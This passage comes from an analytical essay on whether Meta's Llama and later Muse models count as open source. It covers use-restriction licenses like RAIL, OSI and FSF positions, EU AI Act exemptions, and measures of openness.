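Villa considered the relationship between a RAIL license and other forms of governance, such as national regulation and model cards, "underdefined". Llama's policy has similar gaps. It forbids "any other criminal activity" without specifying whose criminal law applies. In some countries it is a crime to insult the head of state. A satirist there who used Llama could breach a contract governed by California law by writing something that is legal in California. Meta's privacy clause is better drafted. It permits the use of sensitive personal information by anyone who has obtained the right under "applicable law", so the rule can vary by country and change when the law does.

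McDuff and colleagues see licenses as a way to fill gaps in the law. They accept that governments are best equipped to deal with a technology in the long term, but argue that AI changes faster than legislation. They add that developers know the weaknesses of their own models. A translation system that makes many mistakes may be fine for entertainment but dangerous for medical documents, and it would be hard to write that distinction into a general statute. This second argument gives little support to Llama's policy, because Meta's lists of prohibited uses for Llama 2 and Llama 4 are nearly identical even though the models are almost two years apart. Meta does not seem to have tailored the lists to each model's weaknesses.

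### Villa's remedies

Villa suggested that the RAIL drafters treat companies and criminals as separate problems. Against harassers, they could let people other than the licensor enforce the terms, as the Cryptographic Autonomy License does. Or they could accept that criminal law is a much better tool against criminals once a model is public. He also proposed that the license require transparency instead of particular conduct, to help real regulators do their work.

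Mitchell's ideas for a stronger license are close to the first of these. Such a license would clearly bind end users, require developers to enforce the terms and report suspected violations upstream, and let people harmed by a violation enforce the restrictions themselves. Llama's policy gives a victim an address to write to but no stated right to sue. Even with that right, a victim would need to identify the harasser and pay a lawyer, and Mitchell noted that a lawsuit can recover only what the violator has.

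Meta's acceptable use policy already requires some transparency. Developers must tell end users about their system's known dangers, and nobody may pass off Llama's output as human work. But these disclosures go to users, while Villa wanted to inform regulators. The duty to disclose dangers also covers only "known" ones, so a company that never tests its product has little to disclose.

### The case for and against use restrictions

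The main argument for behavioral-use clauses is that without them, developers would have to choose between keeping their work secret and releasing it without restrictions. McDuff and colleagues, several of whom belong to the group behind RAIL, interviewed four people who had released AI projects under such licenses. The interviewees wanted to share their work but worried about what others would do with it. Most researchers cannot afford custom legal agreements, so a ready-made license gives them a way to share their work with some restrictions. McDuff and colleagues also argue that the terms deter misuse even without aggressive enforcement, because corporate legal teams check them.

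Villa predicted that RAIL licenses could spread widely regardless of how well they were drafted, because popular models like Stable Diffusion used them and Hugging Face offered them in its license menu. At first he was right. McDuff and colleagues counted 209 RAIL repositories on Hugging Face in September 2022 and 41,700 in January 2024, or 24% of all repositories with a license. Another 3,566 used the Llama 2 license. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* reports that the share had fallen to 12.1% by May 2025, even though that count included Llama and similar licenses. The number of repositories with such licenses still grew because Hugging Face had grown so quickly.

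The Free Software Foundation, which publishes the GPL, rejects these licenses on principle, so the better drafting that might satisfy Mitchell would not change its position. Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses* quotes at length from an April 2026 post in which the foundation called the licenses nonfree and unethical. The foundation objected that they restrict users without giving them what they need to control their own computing, such as the training inputs and source code, so developers can still use the licenses to exercise power over users. It also argued that a ban keeps people from using a program for the common good. The foundation would rather fight injustice through public support for free software and strong copyleft licenses, backed by organizations that can afford to enforce them.

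Much of this disagreement depends on what a developer would do if it could not restrict how people use its model. If it would have kept the model private, releasing it with restrictions gives the public a model it can use for most purposes. But if it would have released the model anyway, the restrictions take some freedom from users, and the people most likely to cause harm ignore them. Meta's 2026 release of Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0 suggests that Meta no longer considers a custom list of forbidden uses necessary for every open-weight model. It does not show whether Meta would have released Llama 2 without one in 2023.

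## Deciding whether to call the release open source

A developer can have good reasons for restricting a model and still be wrong to call it open source. The Open Source Initiative took that position on Llama 2 in July 2023. It held that a license is not open source if it limits competitors' use of the model, though it did not object to Meta setting such a limit. In its view, Meta was confusing open source with "resources available to some users under some conditions".

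### The strict test

OSI said the user threshold and the acceptable use policy conflict with the Open Source Definition (OSD), because the first discriminates against groups and the second restricts fields of endeavor. It said some of the forbidden uses, such as work on critical infrastructure or controlled substances, might do society a lot of good. It also objected to the requirement to obey the law, because laws differ between places and some are unjust.

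In 2025, the Open Source Initiative found that the Llama 3.x licenses fail on the same two points. It also endorsed the Free Software Foundation's finding that the Llama 3.1 license denies users "freedom 0", the freedom to use a program for any purpose. This time it accused Meta of open-washing and asked readers to press Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to change the license. The initiative's complaint that newer licenses keep people in the European Union from using "the model" was too broad, because that exclusion covers only the multimodal models.

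OSI rejects the idea that Llama might be partly open. In *There are no “Degrees of Open”*, it argues that people either have the freedom to use, study, modify and share a program or they don't, so nothing can be "80% open". It warns against repeating a "lost decade" in which cloud companies repackaged open source projects as proprietary services and contributed little back.

The binary test suits a license, since a company's lawyers need to know whether it may use the model. But the lost decade is an awkward example for OSI, because many of those cloud companies were using software under licenses that passed OSI's test, and this did not prevent the concentration of power that OSI worries about.

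### What the Open Source AI Definition adds

The OSD covers only the license, so OSI wrote a separate Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) and published version 1.0 in October 2024. Under the OSAID, anyone must be able to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose without asking permission. The developer must also provide the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

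*Meta's Llama LLMs Spark Debate Over Open Source AI* explains that OSI wants developers to describe their training data and identify where to find it. They don't have to publish it, although the headline of The Verge's *Open-source AI must reveal its training data, per new OSI definition* (2024) could suggest that they do. A developer that trained a model on confidential hospital records could therefore comply by explaining how it obtained, selected and processed them. The Software Freedom Conservancy thought this requirement too lenient, since nobody can fully study a system without its data.

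Llama fails the OSAID on the license, the training code and the data information. Meta said only that Llama 2's training text came from publicly available sources, which is too vague for anyone to assemble a similar collection. Meta responded to the OSAID by arguing that there is no single definition of open source AI and that older definitions do not fit modern models. That is a fair point about data, where even OSI's allies disagree, but it is a weak defense of the license, because OSI had rejected Llama 2 more than a year before the OSAID existed.

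### Villa's two answers on RAIL

In his Sonar post, Villa wrote that the RAIL licenses do not comply with the OSD and that any company requiring absolute freedom over its infrastructure would try to reject them. But he also called them open "in several colloquial senses". He said they are meant to encourage collaboration and respect ethical boundaries, and they make tools available that people can widely, if not universally, use and modify.

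He also suggested that non-lawyers ask whether real people are doing real collaborative work around the project. Stable Diffusion and Bloom did well on this. Hackers were already making Stable Diffusion run faster and in less memory. Villa treated community as a reality check and not as the whole test, because cryptocurrency had shown that a lively community can form on dangerously flawed legal premises.

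The first part of Villa's answer also applies to Llama, since Meta restricts uses as RAIL does and restricts some users too. The second part is fairly favorable to Llama. Meta's campaign page *Open-source AI* features the South Korean start-up Upstage, which fine-tuned Llama (trained it further for its own purposes), and the Japanese start-up Elyza, which used it to develop a commercial Japanese model. A University of Michigan course also reaches a mixed conclusion on Llama 2, describing the codebase as open source by a pragmatic definition but not by OSI's. However, none of Villa's colloquial senses covers a term that excludes a developer's largest rivals, so his leniency toward RAIL may not extend to the user threshold.

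### The open(ish) essay

Villa set out a broader test in an essay for his newsletter. He described "open" as a shortcut for a mix of values, rules and techniques. The shortcut lets people with slightly different principles work together, but it causes anger when their definitions turn out to differ. He promised not to gatekeep because he expected a wave of newcomers to AI to redefine the word, and he did not want to spend his "short life arguing over rigid rules".

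Villa listed four values that he looks for instead. He did so before Meta announced the first LLaMA and has not applied them to it, so any verdict on Llama based on them is an inference.

To judge easy entry, Villa asks whether interested people can "just show up" and contribute something meaningful. They can build on Llama by downloading it, fine-tuning it and publishing the result, but they cannot help make the next Llama because Meta trains it internally and does not share the dataset.

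Governance must give some say to people outside the inner circle. Villa accepted that this could be as little as the right to fork, which means to copy the work and develop it separately. Meta's license permits modified versions, so Llama meets this minimum. But every fork that contains Llama remains under Meta's terms, and outsiders have no say in them.

Villa preferred the word "legibility" to "transparency" because people tend to confuse making something available with making it understandable. Anybody can open a model's weights, for example, but nobody can read them. Llama does poorly on legibility. Meta's model cards and technical papers help developers, but a regulator can't learn from them whether a particular book or website was in the training data.

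Ethical outcomes are harder to judge. Villa was open to licenses that enforce ethics, but he also found it plausible that corporate-style openness does more good than harm, even though it sometimes helps bad actors. He would probably not count Meta's acceptable use policy against Llama just because it exists. The policy counts in Llama's favor only if it changes what people do, and it is more likely to restrain an electric utility than a harasser.

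Villa thought the open source movement had been wrong to treat licensing as the "One True Technique" for transmitting norms, and he was very tolerant of experiments with other tools. He cared more about real collaboration, with information flowing among peers. He found projects run entirely inside one organization "fairly uninteresting", even under a formally open license.

In January 2023, a friend asked Villa what machine learning does to power in the industry. He realized that his draft had not used the word "power" and added a section on it. He concluded that any discussion of "open" is incomplete unless it addresses power, because many people joined the movement to challenge powerful companies and were surprised at how often openness strengthened those companies.

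Llama has probably both helped and hindered competition. A start-up can build on a capable model without depending on a service that OpenAI or Google could reprice or withdraw. But Meta's terms require its biggest rivals to ask permission to use Llama. Fortune (2023) noted the irony, since critics had accused those rivals of keeping their models closed to prevent competition.

Villa's approach is more favorable to Meta than OSI's in that a use restriction does not settle the question. It would also count the people who build on Llama in Meta's favor, which OSI's test does not do. But it is stricter in that a better license would not be enough. OSI cites the database SQLite, which has few contributors and no public roadmap, as proof that a project can be fully open source without much of a community. By the standard of Villa's essay, a model that Meta built alone and released under a perfect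 license would still lack something important.

### Meta's defense

Zuckerberg made Meta's case in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, a July 2024 letter that accompanied Llama 3.1. He compared Llama to Linux, which overtook proprietary versions of Unix partly because it cost less and developers could modify it. He argued that organizations need to fine-tune models on their own data, run them where that data is safe, and avoid lock-in to one supplier. He also thought open models would be safer because more people could examine them. Meta could afford to release Llama because it does not make its money by selling access to models, and it wanted to avoid depending on a rival's platform as it had depended on Apple's.

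Most of these are good arguments for releasing weights but weaker arguments for calling the release open source. A hospital that wants to keep patient records on its own computers benefits from Llama whatever the release is called. Linux, unlike Llama, has no user threshold or list of forbidden uses. The claim about outside scrutiny would be more convincing if Meta released the training data. Meta promises on its campaign page that open source AI is "available to all", which is not true of Llama under its own license.

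Joelle Pineau, then the head of Meta's AI research group, argued instead in The Verge's *Meta’s AI research head wants open source licensing to change* (2023) that AI models carry more risks than software, so licenses should evolve to fit them. One of her concerns was that a model trained on vast amounts of outside material could expose its users to copyright claims that existing licenses do not address. She deferred to lawyers on the details.

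Pineau's concern is reasonable, and Villa had raised a related one about RAIL. He warned that indemnities (promises to cover another party's legal costs) would matter more if the European Union made AI developers liable for harm, and he recommended studying the Eclipse license, which tries to protect volunteer creators. But Meta's license does not relieve users of the risk Pineau described, and it requires Llama 2 users to indemnify Meta against third-party claims arising from their use of the model. Copyright risk also does not explain why a company with 700 million users should need Meta's permission.

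Meta could have chosen a more accurate description. According to Open Future's *The Mirage of Open-Source AI*, Meta described Llama 2 in its release materials as open, open source, and "available for free for research and commercial use". The last description was nearly accurate. Open-washing does not require bad faith, so the charge fits Meta even if its executives believed their definition was better.

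### Whether European law rewards the label

Some critics suspect that Meta calls its models open source for regulatory reasons. The EU's AI Act exempts some open source models from certain duties, and Willison found it credible that Meta uses the term partly for that reason. *Case-in-Point*, a post on OSI's forum, argues that Meta would otherwise gain little from taking over an obscure term. It adds that Meta's French staff pushed the term before an exemption appeared in a draft of the Act, and doubts that this was a coincidence.

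The European Parliament backed an exemption for open source components in June 2023, a month before Llama 2 came out. Meta may have called the model open source with the exemption in mind, but the timing is weak evidence of that, because it would be the same if Meta simply liked the term.

The Act also exempts developers from less than the theory suggests. Under Article 53, providers of qualifying models don't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Meta used about 3.8 × 10^25 for the largest Llama 3.1 model, so no license could have exempted it.

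For smaller models, the Act requires a license that lets people freely access, use, modify and distribute the model, regardless of how the release is marketed. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, restrictions triggered by the number of users disqualify a license, and Llama's user threshold is such a restriction. The guidelines allow narrow, proportionate restrictions for safety, so they are more lenient than the OSD about forbidden uses.

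Llama therefore probably does not qualify, even though Meta calls it open source. The label could still have helped Meta before the guidelines appeared, when it was less clear what counted as an open source license under the Act and companies were lobbying over it. In *Meta faces new 'open washing' accusations with AI whitepaper*, Kelly quotes Amanda Brock of the industry group OpenUK, who argues that open-washing has become a problem for society because regulators now attach legal exceptions to the words "open source". The Commission's list reduces that danger by making officials look at the license's terms.

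### Measuring degrees of openness

Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse disagree with OSI's view that openness is binary. Their 2024 study, *Rethinking open source generative AI*, rated more than 45 text and image generators as open, partial or closed on each of 14 dimensions, including training data, weights, documentation and licensing. Many models that developers called open source had open weights at best, and many developers withheld information about training data. The Llama models ranked near the bottom. They concluded that openness has many parts and comes in degrees, so neither a license nor a download link should decide whether a model counts as open. Their European Open Source AI Index applies the same approach to newer models.

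A graded index can show that one model has a documented dataset and another does not, a difference that is lost if OSI fails both. But a total score can hide the lack of the one feature a user needs. A company above Meta's user threshold needs Meta's permission to use Llama, and if Meta refuses, Llama's points for documentation do not help the company.

The Model Openness Tool, which the Linux Foundation hosts, sorts releases into three classes and counts only components that have open licenses. The lowest class requires the architecture, the final weights and basic documentation. The middle class adds training and testing code, and the highest adds the datasets. Llama's weights do not have an open license, so Llama should not reach even the lowest class.

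A release should have to meet the license test before anyone calls it open source. Scientists and regulators can then use a list of its published parts to see how much they have to work with. Llama is an open-weight model under a restrictive license. Describing it this way credits Meta for making the weights downloadable and lets users know that they should read the terms.

### What Muse Glimmer changes

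Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters, on August 10, 2026. Meta distilled it from a larger model, Muse Spark, by training it to imitate that model. Glimmer's license is Apache 2.0, which OSI approved long ago. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) calls the model open source in its headline.

Glimmer's Apache 2.0 license avoids OSI's original objections to Llama. A company of any size may use Glimmer for any purpose, and nobody has to put Meta's brand on a product or a derived model. Europeans may use it even though it handles images.

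The objections about data remain. In the model card, which the Hugging Face user arpecious reposted in *Optime 30B*, Meta describes the training data in one sentence, as coming from public sources, third parties and Meta's own products and services. The card lists only weights and model components as released, with no dataset or training code. On that evidence, Glimmer has an open source license but fails the OSAID. "Open weights under an open source license" would be a more precise name than Hugging Face's.

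The card also refers to a usage policy, but has a placeholder where the link should be. Apache 2.0 has no list of forbidden uses, and the card presents the policy as part of its advice on responsible use, so the policy probably does not bind anyone the way Llama's does.

By Villa's values, Glimmer improves on Llama mainly in governance, because people can fork it without staying under Meta's custom terms. It is no more legible, and Meta still built it internally. The question of power also remains open, because Glimmer is a small copy of a stronger model. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported that Meta promised on the same day to open the weights of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks.

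On October 15, Meta released Muse Spark Open, a version of that model with extra safety training, but returned to a custom license. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (Meta, 2026) mentions "limited commercial terms", and *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026) describes them in more detail.

| License term | Llama 4 | Muse Glimmer | Muse Spark Open |
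|---|---|---|---|
| Who must get separate permission | Companies with over 700 million monthly users | Nobody | Companies that sell the model as a hosted service and have over $20 million in annual revenue |
| Military and critical infrastructure uses | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Required label on products | "Built with Llama" | None | "Built with Muse Spark Open" |

Unlike Llama's user threshold, the new revenue limit applies only to companies that sell the model as a service. But far more companies have $20 million in revenue than have 700 million users, so a modest hosting business may need Meta's agreement.

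In *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*, Constantin (2026) suggests that Meta's split between open and closed models fits the incentives created by the AI Act's exemption. That seems right for Glimmer but doubtful for Muse Spark Open, because the Commission's guidelines also disqualify licenses that require separate commercial agreements for particular uses.

Constantin also quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, as saying that for reasons of safety and capability Meta "will generally not open-source our most powerful models". Meta's announcement of Muse Spark Open calls the model "open-weight" and never open source.
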